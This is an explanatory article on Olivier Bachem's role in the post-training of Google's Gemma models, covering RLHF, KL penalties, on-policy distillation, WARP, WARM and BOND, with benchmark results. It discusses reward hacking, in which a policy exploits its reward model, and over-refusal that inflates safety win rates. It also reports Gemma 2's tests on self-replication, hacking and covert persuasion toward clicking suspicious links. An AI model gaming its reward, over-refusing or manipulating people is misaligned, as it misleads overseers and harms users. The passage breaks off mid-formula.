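# Olivier Bachem and the post-training of Google DeepMind's Gemma and Gemini models

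## Bachem's role and the post-training of the first Gemma

Olivier Bachem is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. As of 2026, his profile describes him as a research scientist and senior director who co-leads Gemma, a family of open-weight language models. Google publishes their weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up each model, so anyone can download and run them. Google does not publish the weights of Gemini, the related family of models it uses in its own products.

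Bachem's documented work on Gemma is in post-training, the work developers do after a language model has learned to predict text to make it follow instructions and behave acceptably. In 2024 Google credited him and six colleagues with the reinforcement learning for a version of Gemma built for programming. He is listed in the credits of all four Gemma generations and is a senior author of several papers whose methods later Gemma models use. The credits do not show which decisions in a released model were his, and two colleagues, Robert Dadashi and Léonard Hussenot, each write that they lead Gemma's post-training.

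### From clustering to language models

Bachem studied economics and statistics before moving into machine learning. According to Google Research's *Olivier Bachem*, a staff profile from his earlier years at the company, he earned a bachelor's degree in economics at St. Gallen, master's degrees in quantitative finance and in statistics, and then a doctorate at ETH Zurich under Andreas Krause. His dissertation was on coresets, small summaries of large data sets with a mathematical guarantee of how well they approximate the full data. The Org's *Olivier Bachem*, a business directory entry, dates his doctorate to 2014 to 2017 and his start at Google to April 2018. It also lists him as a co-founder of PriceHubble, a property-data company.

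Bachem joined Google Brain, the research group that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023. He first worked on disentangled representations, which separate the independent factors behind a model's data, such as an object's shape and colour. He and his co-authors showed that a model can't learn to do this without labels unless its designer builds in assumptions. He then moved to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn reward. For one paper, he and his colleagues trained more than 250,000 simulated agents to find out which of about fifty implementation choices affect the result.

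Two of the papers on the Google Research page address problems that came up again in Gemma. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2022), Bachem and his co-authors kept an agent close to its data by subtracting a penalty from the reward when it chose actions whose consequences the data could not predict. A 2023 paper on summarisation rewarded a language model for staying consistent with the source article. The *Olivier Bachem* page on dblp, a standard computer science bibliography, gives the second paper's full author list, which includes five of the six people who later shared his reinforcement-learning credit on Gemma. Most of the group had therefore worked together on language models before the first Gemma's release.

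A search found one interview with him, TWIML AI's *Disentangled Representations & Google Research Football with Olivier Bachem* (2019), which is about those two early projects. It found no talk or post giving his views on alignment or AI safety.

### Who did what on Gemma

Evidence about Bachem's part in Gemma comes from credits in technical reports, the order of author lists and people's descriptions of their own jobs. A credit shows that the team counted him among the people who made the model, and occasionally gives his function, but it doesn't show how much he did. In machine learning, the last author is usually the senior researcher who supervised the work, though this is only a custom. A job description on a personal page is the most direct of these records, but it is written by the person with the most reason to describe the role generously.

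The most specific credit for Bachem is in *CodeGemma*, the report on Gemma's programming version, where Zhao, Hui, Howland and colleagues (2024) thank him under the heading "Reinforcement Learning", along with Johan Ferret, Léonard Hussenot, Nino Vieillard, Pier Giuseppe Sessa, Robert Dadashi and Sertan Girgin. The main Gemma reports list people by rank, without their functions. The evidence for Gemini is weaker. *Olivier Bachem*, an entry in the outside directory LLMpeople, links him to the report on the first Gemini without giving his category, and does not list Gemini 2.5.

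| Report | Bachem's credit |
|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (2024) | Contributor |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | Core contributor, last of 28 names in a list that is not alphabetical |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | Technical advisor, one of six |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | Core contributor, in an alphabetical list |
| Gemini 1.0 (2023) | In LLMpeople's list of his reports; category unconfirmed |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Unconfirmed |

Bachem's dblp page lists neither Gemini report, but it also omits the Gemma 1 and Gemma 3 reports, which do credit him, so a report's absence from the page doesn't show that he was left out of its credits. The changes in his credit category from one Gemma report to the next don't show how his career developed, because the team redrew the categories each time. An advisor to Gemma 3 may have had more or less say than a core contributor to Gemma 2.

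The same bibliography lists him as last author on the papers that introduced on-policy distillation, WARP and BOND, and second to last on WARM, where Ferret comes last. On-policy distillation trains a small model on a larger one's judgements, WARP and WARM average models, and BOND trains a model to imitate the best of several answers. In the July 2025 report on MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, his name comes directly after that of Armand Joulin, the overall lead of Gemma. This order is consistent with a move towards co-leading the project, but it is weak evidence.

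Joulin's position is clearer, because the credits name him as a lead of the first Gemma, with Noah Fiedel and Evan Senter, and as the sole lead of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal, Algayres and colleagues, 2026) drops the lead category and lists Joulin, Dadashi, Hussenot and Bachem alphabetically among the core contributors.

Post-training had its own leaders, Robert Dadashi and Léonard Hussenot. In *Robert Dadashi's Homepage*, Dadashi writes that he has led it since late 2023, and he names Gemma 1, 2, 3 and 3n. Before that he built the human-feedback layer of the first Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. In *Léonard Hussenot*, Hussenot writes that he leads the Gemma post-training team and contributed to the post-training of many versions of Bard and Gemini. Neither page is dated, so they may have led the work together or one after the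 other. The credits support both accounts, listing each man as a core contributor to Gemma 1 and a technical lead of Gemma 3, and Dadashi also as a technical lead of Gemma 2. Bachem's claim to co-lead Gemma as a whole is compatible with theirs, but it would be wrong to call the team's work "Bachem's post-training".

### The Gemma 1 recipe

Google released the first Gemma on 21 February 2024, in sizes of about 2 billion and 7 billion weights. Each size came in a pre-trained version and an instruction-tuned (IT) version, which had been through post-training. A pre-trained model continues text, so when a user gives it a question, it may answer or it may produce several more questions like it, because the web has pages of both kinds.

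Developers begin to correct this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training the model to imitate example answers to prompts. In *Gemma*, Mesnard, Hardin, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) used only English text, some written by people and some generated by machines. They removed machine-generated examples that contained certain personal information, toxic or unsafe answers, or a model's mistaken statements about its own identity, as well as duplicates. They also found that including examples of hedging, refusal and careful attribution to the text in the prompt improved several measures of factual accuracy without degrading the others.

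The team used a larger language model as a judge to choose between mixtures of training data. For each prompt held out of training, they generated one answer from the model under test and one from a baseline model, shuffled the two and had the judge pick the better one. Separate sets of prompts covered instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety. The team guided the judging with written rubrics and principles intended to align it with human preferences.

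SFT can only teach what the examples contain, and good examples are slow to write. People find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. The Gemma team collected pairs of answers with a human rater's choice between them and fitted a reward model, a model that gives any answer a score. They fitted it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

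P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices more probable, by reducing −log P for the answer they chose. If the reward model initially scores the preferred answer one point behind, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Once the preferred answer is one point ahead, the loss has fallen to 0.31. A score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself, because the formula uses only the differences between scores, and adding ten points to every answer would change no prediction.

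The reward model then takes the place of the human rater, and the language model becomes the policy, the thing that reinforcement learning trains. Write x for a prompt, y for an answer, π(y|x) for the policy's probability of giving that answer and π_SFT(y|x) for the probability that the model gave it at the end of SFT. The aim is to maximise the average, over prompts and over the policy's own answers, of

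r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. It grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the SFT model, and the weight β controls its strength.

For example, if the reward model scores an answer at 2.0 and training has made that answer e^5 (about 148) times likelier than it was after SFT, then with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × ln(e^5) = 0.5, and the answer nets 1.5. Another answer that scores only 1.6, but whose probability has not changed, nets 1.6. Shifting probability towards this lower-scoring answer therefore raises the policy's average net score.

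The objective also has an exact solution. The best possible policy multiplies each answer's SFT probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A reward lead of half a point therefore multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 148 (e^5) when β = 0.1, but by only about 1.65 when β = 1. In effect, a smaller β means that the developers trust their reward model more. The Gemma report does not give the β the team used or the number of human comparisons behind the reward scores.

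No one can compute this solution directly, because there are too many possible answers to list. The team approached it with a variant of REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the program deducts the penalty. An update then makes the answer more or less likely, depending on the net score. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about the training of open models, considered the mention of REINFORCE one of the more informative lines in a report otherwise light on technical detail (*Google ships it*, 2024). He had heard rumours that Google used REINFORCE instead of PPO, a more elaborate algorithm that many other groups used for RLHF. REINFORCE is simpler to program, but its updates are noisy. Lambert suggested that Google could average out the noise with large batches, and that it might need very good reward models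 to make the method work.

### Reward hacking

A reward model estimates human judgement from a limited number of comparisons, and it is most reliable on answers that resemble the ones raters saw. Training pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers, which include both answers people would prefer and answers the reward model overrates. If raters tended to pick the longer of two answers, for instance, the policy may learn to pad its answers. This is called reward hacking, where the score rises but people do not judge the answers to be better.

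Bachem's 2023 summarisation paper involved a mild form of the same risk. The reward measured whether the source article supported the summary, so a model could easily score well by saying little or copying sentences from the article. He and his co-authors warned that improving consistency could make summaries less informative or more extractive, and they studied this trade-off as well as the gains.

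In Gemma 1, the KL penalty was one defence against reward hacking. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is more likely to be accurate. But it penalises useful changes as much as exploits, so a strong penalty also limits real improvement. As in the SFT stage, the team also used a high-capacity model to compare the policy's answers with those of baseline models, and relied on these comparisons to tune the training settings and limit reward hacking. Lambert took the mention of a high-capacity model as a sign that Google used a large reward model, but *Gemma* describes an automatic rater, which checks the result of training and does not supply the reward.

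This check can miss a bias that the automatic rater shares with the reward model, such as a bias toward longer responses, because both scores rise together. Human comparison of the finished models is the better test.

### How Gemma 1 scored

The Gemma team sent release candidates to human raters, who compared them with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, an open model from the French company Mistral. The win rates below are for the original release, Gemma 1.0, and count each tie as half a win. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

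| Model | Instruction following, about 1,000 prompts | Safety, about 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B IT | 51.7% (49.6 to 53.8) | 58.0% (55.9 to 60.1) |
| Gemma 2B IT | 41.6% (39.5 to 43.7) | 56.5% (54.4 to 58.6) |

In instruction following, the larger Gemma model was level with Mistral's, since the confidence interval for its win rate includes 50%, and the smaller one was clearly behind. On safety, raters preferred both Gemma models to Mistral's. The 7B model won 42.9% of the safety comparisons, lost 26.9% and tied 30.2%.

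These safety figures compare Gemma with a single rival and do not give a violation rate, the share of test prompts on which a model's answer breaks the developer's content policy. If both answers to a prompt are bad, the less bad one still wins. The 2B model follows instructions worse than its rival but wins on safety, which may be partly because it refuses more often, and win rates alone cannot rule that out.

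Automatic safety benchmarks gave a more mixed picture. The Gemma team later updated the instruction-tuned models to version 1.1 and published both sets of scores in *Gemma*. A selection for the 7B models:

| Benchmark | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Gemma 1.0 | Gemma 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicity (lower is better) | 8.44 | 7.90 | 8.04 |
| Toxigen (lower is better) | 61.77 | 39.59 | 38.75 |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 48.54 | 44.84 | 45.34 |
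| BBQ, ambiguous (higher is better) | 97.53 | 92.54 | 86.06 |
| BBQ, disambiguated (higher is better) | 84.45 | 71.99 | 85.08 |

Gemma produced less toxic text than Mistral's model, by a wide margin on Toxigen, but did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods. BBQ, the most interesting of these benchmarks for post-training, tests for social stereotypes with questions about people. In half of the questions the text is ambiguous and the right answer is that one cannot tell, while in the other half the text settles the answer. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, the score on the ambiguous half fell by more than six points and the score on the other half rose by thirteen, so an average of the two would show only an improvement. The most likely explanation is that the updated model gave definite answers more often, whether or not the text supported them.

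Google could not guarantee that the effects of post-training would last once others could download Gemma's weights. A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter inputs and outputs, but it cannot do so when others run the model themselves. The Gemma team acknowledged that they could not prevent bad actors from fine-tuning the model for malicious purposes, whatever the terms of use, and they called the release irreversible. They judged the release acceptable because larger and more capable systems were already available, so they expected it to have a negligible effect on overall AI risk. This argument concerns what Gemma added in early 2024, and it gets weaker as open models approach the best closed ones.

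The update also covered the programming models. Google published CodeGemma on 9 April 2024 and version 1.1 on 3 May. The pre-trained 7B model stayed the same, so the changes in the instruction-tuned 7B model came from post-training. The instruction-tuned model's score on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, rose from 56.1% to 60.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pre-trained model scored 44.2%. The first round of instruction tuning lowered that to 41.2%, and the second raised it to 47.3%.

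*CodeGemma* attributes the difference between the versions to a new reinforcement-learning algorithm, based on the one in Gemma 1.1, and to changes in how the team generated synthetic data. The team made both changes at once and published no experiment that separates their effects, and neither report describes the new algorithm. It is therefore unknown how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning in the one release for which Google credited Bachem with reinforcement learning by name.

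## On-policy distillation, policy averaging and Gemma 2, 2023 to 2024

Google released Gemma 2 in mid-2024. Its post-training is easier to trace than Gemma 1's because the Gemma 2 report cites research papers for two of the steps, on-policy distillation and weight averaging. Bachem is the last author of a paper cited for each.

### Distillation on the student's own text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities of a stronger teacher model. Ordinary distillation does this at every point in a fixed set of texts, written by people or by the teacher. The student learns more from this than from plain imitation, which shows it only the token that came next.

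The weakness of this method is that the student trains on good passages it did not write, but in use has to continue from its own words. If it makes a mistake in the first line of an arithmetic solution, it has to go on from a line unlike any in its training data, which can lead to more mistakes.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, took a remedy from robotics, where a learner acts and an expert then labels what it should have done. The student writes an answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities at each token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Their general loss mixes both kinds of text:

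L = (1 − λ) · (average of D over the fixed texts) + λ · (average of D over the student's own texts)

D measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's, averaged over the tokens of a text. λ is the share of student-written text, so λ = 0 is ordinary distillation and λ = 1 is fully on-policy.

The developer also chooses the divergence D. Forward KL sums p_T · log(p_T / p_S) over the possible next tokens, where p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S the student's, and reverse KL swaps the two. The choice matters when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives three words probabilities of 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%. One student spreads its probability evenly over all three, and another puts 98% on the first word and 1% on each of the others. Forward KL is 0.36 for the even student and 1.59 for the concentrated one, so it favours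 the even student, even though that student picks the teacher's 1% word a third of the time. Reverse KL is 0.91 for the even student and 0.63 for the concentrated one, so it favours the concentrated student, even though that student almost never picks the second word. In practice reverse KL tends to give better but less varied answers.

A mixed option, the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares both models with a blend of the two, m = β · p_T + (1 − β) · p_S:

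D = β · KL(p_T ‖ m) + (1 − β) · KL(p_S ‖ m)

With β near 0 it behaves like forward KL in training, and with β near 1 like reverse KL.

The update changes the student's probabilities at each token but does not account for how those probabilities affect which texts the student writes, which keeps the method close to supervised learning. Yuxian Gu and colleagues published a similar method, MiniLLM, at about the same time, but treated distillation as a reinforcement-learning problem. Agarwal and colleagues argued that their own method was simpler and more stable, since MiniLLM needed several additions to control noisy updates, reward hacking and a bias in answer length.

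### What the distillation experiments found

The experiments used T5, an older family of open Google models. The teacher had about 3 billion weights, and the students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million. All the students went through SFT first, because a teacher's feedback is of little use until the student can write passable text.

| Task | Measure | Improvement, as a multiple of that from older distillation methods |
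|---|---|---|
| Summarising news articles | Word-pair overlap with a human summary (ROUGE-2) | 2.1 |
| Translating English to German | Similarity to a reference translation (BLEU) | 1.7 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Correct final answers | 1.9 |

These multiples are averages over the student sizes and compare improvements over the starting student, not final scores. The translation students had little room to improve, since the smallest started at 25.6 BLEU and the teacher scored 28. In arithmetic, the 250-million-parameter student started at 10.2% and the teacher scored 27.9%.

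Training on the student's own text mattered more than the amount of data. In summarisation, on-policy distillation using 5% of the articles and no human summaries beat ordinary distillation using all the articles and their human summaries. In arithmetic, results generally improved as the share of student-generated text rose above a quarter.

The experiment closest to Gemma's use was instruction tuning on 5.36 million examples from 62 tasks. Reverse KL did best, but the reported gains were only two percentage points on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and one on MMLU, a set of exam questions. All of these tests used small models and automatic scores, so they could not show how much the method would help a chat model judged by people.

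Agarwal and colleagues also combined distillation with reinforcement learning. The student maximised

(1 − α) · reward − α · D

where the second term ties it to the teacher and not, like the usual KL penalty, to its own starting point. They took the reward from Bachem's 2023 summarisation paper. The 250-million student wrote summaries that were more consistent with the articles than those of its teacher, a model twelve times larger, and they scored higher on ROUGE-2 than the earlier paper's method. Distillation alone might not have achieved this, because a student also learns its teacher's factual errors.

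### Why developers can average models

A KL penalty limits reward hacking and keeps the model from forgetting what it learned in pre-training, but it also lowers the reward the model achieves. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) tried to improve this trade-off by averaging weights.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a useless network if they started from different random weights, because the same weight can have unrelated roles in each. Fine-tuning models from a common starting point moves their weights only slightly, and researchers have found that models on the straight line between two such models also perform well. This property, called linear mode connectivity, is not guaranteed in general. Part of the explanation is that when weights change only a little, a network's outputs change roughly in proportion, so averaging the weights is similar to averaging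 the predictions. Errors peculiar to one model then partly cancel, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals.

Ramé's *Rewarded soups* (2023) had already interpolated between policies trained on different rewards. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averaged reward models. WARP averages the policy at three points in a repeating cycle.

### WARP step by step

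The cycle starts with several copies of the SFT model, each of which goes through its own reinforcement learning. In place of the fixed SFT model, WARP's KL penalty uses an anchor that follows the policy and moves after every training step:

θ_anchor ← (1 − μ) · θ_anchor + μ · θ_policy

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights. With μ = 0.01, the anchor moves 1% of the way to the current policy at each step, so a policy from 69 steps ago counts half as much as the current one. The anchor starts at the SFT model but can move far from it over thousands of steps, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it gets from the SFT model.

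WARP then merges the trained policies. Write δ₁ and δ₂ for the changes that training made to two copies, and Ω for the angle between these changes. Spherical interpolation combines them as

θ_merged = θ_start + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · δ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · δ₂

where λ sets the mix, with 0.5 giving each policy an equal share. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in distillation.) Ramé and colleagues applied the formula to each of the model's 28 layers separately.

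Spherical interpolation uses sines because the changes turned out to be nearly perpendicular, even though the runs differed only in the order of their prompts. Take two perpendicular changes of length 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their ordinary average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length √0.5, or 0.71, so linear averaging leaves the merged model closer to the start than either of the models it combines. Spherical interpolation multiplies each change by sin 45° / sin 90° = 0.71, which gives (0.71, 0.71), with length 1, so the merged model is as far from the start as they are. In the experiments, spherical merging raised the reward more, while linear merging mainly reduced the KL.

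Finally, WARP pulls the merged model part of the way back:

θ_next = (1 − η) · θ_start + η · θ_merged

With η = 0.3, the setting the researchers usually chose, the model keeps 30% of the merged change, so the length of the change in the example above falls from 1 to 0.3. This lowers the reward somewhat, but it lowers the KL proportionally more. The resulting model is the starting point for the next cycle.

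### What WARP gained on Gemma 7B

Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on Gemma 7B with the largest reward model available to them. In single runs with the fixed SFT anchor, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 with β = 0.1 and about −0.46 with β = 0.01. Without a penalty, the reward rose very fast, but the KL reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, which they took as a sign of reward hacking. The moving anchor gave a higher reward than the fixed one at a given KL. Merging and pulling back improved the trade-off further, and merging five policies worked better than merging two.

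These curves depend on the reward model's scores, and the researchers acknowledged that the reward model was accurate only close to the SFT model. They therefore also compared their models' answers side by side with those of Mistral's models. An answer scored 1.5 if it was "much better", 1 if "better", 0.5 if "slightly better" and 0 for a tie. Worse answers received the corresponding negative scores.

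| Model | Against Mistral 7B v0.2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.0 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with a moving anchor | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, 1 cycle | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, 3 cycles | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, 5 cycles | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The single run with a moving anchor only matched Gemma 1.1, so the gain over the released model came with merging and repeated cycles. The gain was modest. Even the best average score against Mixtral was well below "slightly better", and there was no further improvement after the third cycle.

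The third-cycle version also beat Gemma 1.1 on all six standard benchmarks tested. It scored 66.8% on GSM8K, against 55.6% for Gemma 1.1, and 57.6% on MMLU, against 56.4%. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of WARP, because Google had not trained Gemma 1.1 as a control for the experiment and may have used a different reward model and data.

Three cycles of WARP with two policies took 46,000 training steps, about five times the 9,000 steps of a single run. Ramé and colleagues called this extra computation "a feature rather than a bug" because it lets developers turn more computing power into better post-training. They also wrote that WARP leaves other problems of RLHF unsolved and that repeated cycles would need repeated safety assessments.

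### Later tests of the idea

Outside researchers have since tested parts of WARP. The least favourable result is in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), in which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of RLHF on a model with 410 million weights. In each round they collected new preferences, using a much larger reward model in place of human raters, and retrained the reward model. Restarting every round from the SFT model was robust. With other starting points, including WARP's partial return, the policy often failed to recover if it had exploited the reward model early on.

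This concern applies to WARP, which carries part of each cycle's change into the next and keeps the same reward model throughout, so a fault learned in the first cycle may survive. But Wolf and colleagues did not merge parallel policies and used a KL penalty a thousand times weaker than WARP's, so early exploitation was more likely in their set-up. They also found that gains shrank after about three rounds, as in WARP.

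The moving anchor has better support. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) penalised distance from both the starting model and the current policy, which amounts to using a reference between them. On 1,000 helpfulness prompts, an LLM judge preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 88.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for standard PPO. This reference blends the two models' probabilities and always includes the starting model, so the result is evidence for letting the reference move but not for WARP's exact rule.

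Like WARP, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) use a moving average as the anchor. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* trains a Gemma model with 9 billion weights.

### The Gemma 2 recipe

Gemma 2 came in sizes of about 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. In *Gemma 2* (2024), Riviere, Pathak, Sessa and colleagues described a post-training process that again used SFT followed by RLHF, but with several changes.

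A larger teacher model now generated most of the example answers for SFT. The team did not name it, but it must have been larger than any released Gemma, since the 27B model also had a teacher. Some of the prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. The team used the users' prompts but not the chatbots' answers.

The team also distilled "from the teacher on the student's distribution", meaning on text the student wrote, and cited both Agarwal and colleagues and the MiniLLM paper for this step. They did not give the share of student-written text or the divergence they used, so the report does not show which of the two methods was closer to Google's.

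The Gemma 2 team used an RLHF algorithm similar to that of Gemma 1.1 and cited only the first Gemma report for it. The reward model was new, an order of magnitude larger than the policy, and better suited to multi-turn conversations. Lambert had guessed that Google relied on large reward models for Gemma 1, and the team confirmed that it used one for Gemma 2.

At the end, Google averaged models from runs of the whole process with different training settings, citing *WARP* by Ramé and colleagues. *WARP* had suggested varying the settings to make the merged policies more diverse. But *Gemma 2* does not mention a moving anchor, spherical interpolation or repeated cycles, so the citation does not show that Google ran the full WARP procedure.

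Google also used distillation to pre-train the 2B and 9B models, which is the report's main finding. In a trial with a 2B student and a 7B teacher, distillation raised the average score on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. This was ordinary distillation on existing text, so the result is not evidence for on-policy distillation. The team published no experiment that removed on-policy distillation, the larger reward model or averaging from post-training, so the results below apply to the whole recipe.

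### How people rated Gemma 2

On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote blind between two models' answers, Gemma 2 27B had an Arena score of 1218, ahead of Meta's Llama 3 70B at 1206. A lead of 12 points corresponds to winning about 52% of votes, so Gemma 2 27B matched a model more than twice its size. The 9B model scored 1187, level with an early version of GPT-4 at 1186. OpenAI's GPT-4o led the table with 1286, which implies it would win about 60% of votes against Gemma 2 27B.

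Google's own raters scored the models on separate sets of prompts. The safety figures below are win rates against GPT-4o, counting a tie as half a win. The raters scored satisfaction from 1 to 5 after 500 conversations, which averaged 8.4 user turns.

| Model | Prompts with every instruction followed | Safety against GPT-4o | User satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24.3% | 42.8% | 3.32 |
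| Gemma 2 2B | 26.5% | 57.5% | 3.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34.1% | 57.8% | 4.04 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.7% | 55.0% | 4.20 |

The new 2B model beat the old 7B on every measure, most clearly on safety and conversation. Larger models followed instructions better but were not safer. Google also measured the violation rate, using synthetic hostile prompts and human raters. It reported a significantly lower rate overall but did not give the figures.

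### Safety benchmarks and dangerous capabilities

The automatic safety benchmarks improved unevenly.

| Benchmark | Gemma 1.1 2B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 1.1 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicity (lower is better) | 7.03 | 8.16 | 8.04 | 8.25 | 8.84 |
| Toxigen (lower is better) | 29.64 | 48.32 | 38.75 | 39.30 | 38.42 |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 44.24 | 43.72 | 45.34 | 50.27 | 51.60 |
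| BBQ, ambiguous (higher is better) | 58.97 | 83.20 | 86.06 | 88.58 | 85.99 |
| BBQ, disambiguated (higher is better) | 53.90 | 69.31 | 85.08 | 82.67 | 86.94 |

The larger models resisted common falsehoods better than Gemma 1.1 7B, but their output was no less toxic. The 2B model did much better than its predecessor on both parts of BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, but much worse on Toxigen, a toxicity test. Human raters had preferred the 2B model to GPT-4o on safety, so the human ratings and the benchmarks were measuring different things.

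Google also tested whether the 27B model had capabilities that could contribute to extreme harm. In hacking exercises, where a model must break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret, it solved 34 of 76 problems in an easier public set. CodeGemma 7B had solved 12 of these, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, had solved 62. On two harder sets, the 27B model solved 1 of 13 and 0 of 13. In ten tasks that involved copying itself to other machines and acquiring resources, it completed 22 of 45 intermediate steps but none of the tasks from start to finish. The team reported that its knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards was low, but gave no scores.

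The team repeated their judgement from Gemma 1 that the release would have a negligible effect on overall risk. They described no test of a version fine-tuned for harm.

In persuasion tests with human participants, 80% said they felt a personal connection with the model after a role-played chat between old friends, compared with 69% for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. When the model had a hidden goal, it got 34% of participants to click a suspicious link and 11% to run obscure code, which was not significantly different from the Gemini models. It moved participants' beliefs 18 points towards the truth when it argued for the right answer to a factual question. Its arguments for wrong answers had no measurable effect, whereas those of human persuaders moved beliefs 23 points away from the truth.

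## Reward-model averaging, best-of-N distillation and Gemma 3, 2024 to 2025

Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025. For its post-training, the Gemma team kept distillation and policy averaging and cited two more methods that Bachem had helped develop, WARM and BOND. Gemma 3 scored far higher than Gemma 2 in mathematics and in human votes, but barely improved at recalling facts.

### How WARM averages reward models

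In *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues attributed reward hacking to the policy's drift away from the answers the raters compared and to noise in the raters' choices. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, for instance, raters agreed only 72.6% of the time.

One remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and average their scores. But every model in the ensemble has to score every answer, so running ten reward models takes ten times as much compute as running one. Google would need a lot of compute for this, because its reward model for Gemma 2 was already about ten times larger than the policy.

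WARM averages the models' weights, not their scores:

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

Here φ₁ to φ_M are the weights of M reward models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. Starting from the same model makes it possible to average the weights, as it does for policies in WARP. To make the reward models differ, Ramé and colleagues varied the training settings and the order of the data, and started the runs from different points along one SFT run. The developer still has to train M reward models, but only has to run one during reinforcement learning.

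They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 25% of the training comparisons to test resistance to noisy labels. The averaged model reproduced fewer of these false labels than an ensemble did. It was also more accurate than the ensemble on summaries from other language models, though by less than a percentage point when they combined two reward models.

They explained the difference with a simplified two-layer network. Suppose each training run learns a given feature of the text with probability p. An ensemble gives that feature a weight proportional to p, while weight averaging gives it a weight proportional to p², because averaging scales the feature by p in each layer. For example, 90% of runs might learn whether a summary covers the main point, while 10% learn a chance pattern in the mislabelled examples. If the two features are otherwise equally strong, the ensemble gives the common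 one 9 times the weight of the rare one, and weight averaging gives it 81 times the weight.

Ramé and colleagues acknowledged that averaging fails to remove a bias that nearly every run learns, such as a preference for long summaries.

### The summarisation experiment and what ensembles miss

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on a standard summarisation data set, using a large Google language model, PaLM-L, instead of human raters to choose between summaries. They trained small reward models on its choices and used them to train a policy. They tracked the policy's real progress with a separate, larger reward model. When they trained the policy with a single small reward model, the larger model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the SFT model. Averaging six small reward models raised the peak score and delayed the collapse. Averaging ten delayed the collapse further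 but did not raise the peak any higher.

The policy trained with six averaged reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with the best single one. PaLM-L also judged these comparisons, so the win rate shows that WARM captured PaLM-L's preferences better than a single reward model did, but it is not evidence about human preferences.

Research on ensembles suggests that some reward hacking would remain. Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that ensembles reduce the problem. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues examined cases where ensembles fail. In one, all the reward models gave short answers high scores, so the policy learned to write them and the ensemble helped little. In another, the preference data slightly favoured copying, and RLHF greatly amplified this. The reward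 models agreed in such cases because they all shared the same error.

WARM is also vulnerable to biases that its reward models share, and it has fewer ways to avoid them than an ensemble does. An ensemble can combine reward models with different architectures and pre-training, which are less likely to share a bias, but weight averaging needs models that start from the same pre-trained model.

### What BOND trains a model to imitate

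Best-of-N sampling improves a model's answers without further training. The developer samples N answers, scores them with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, so generating each reply takes about N times as much compute. In *BOND*, first posted in July 2024, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce, in a single sample, answers like those best-of-N would select.

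They began by working out how often best-of-N returns each answer. Let π_ref(y) be the original model's probability of giving answer y, and p(y) the probability that a random answer from that model scores no higher than y. The target is

π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) · p(y)^(N−1) · (1 + q + q² + … + q^(N−1))

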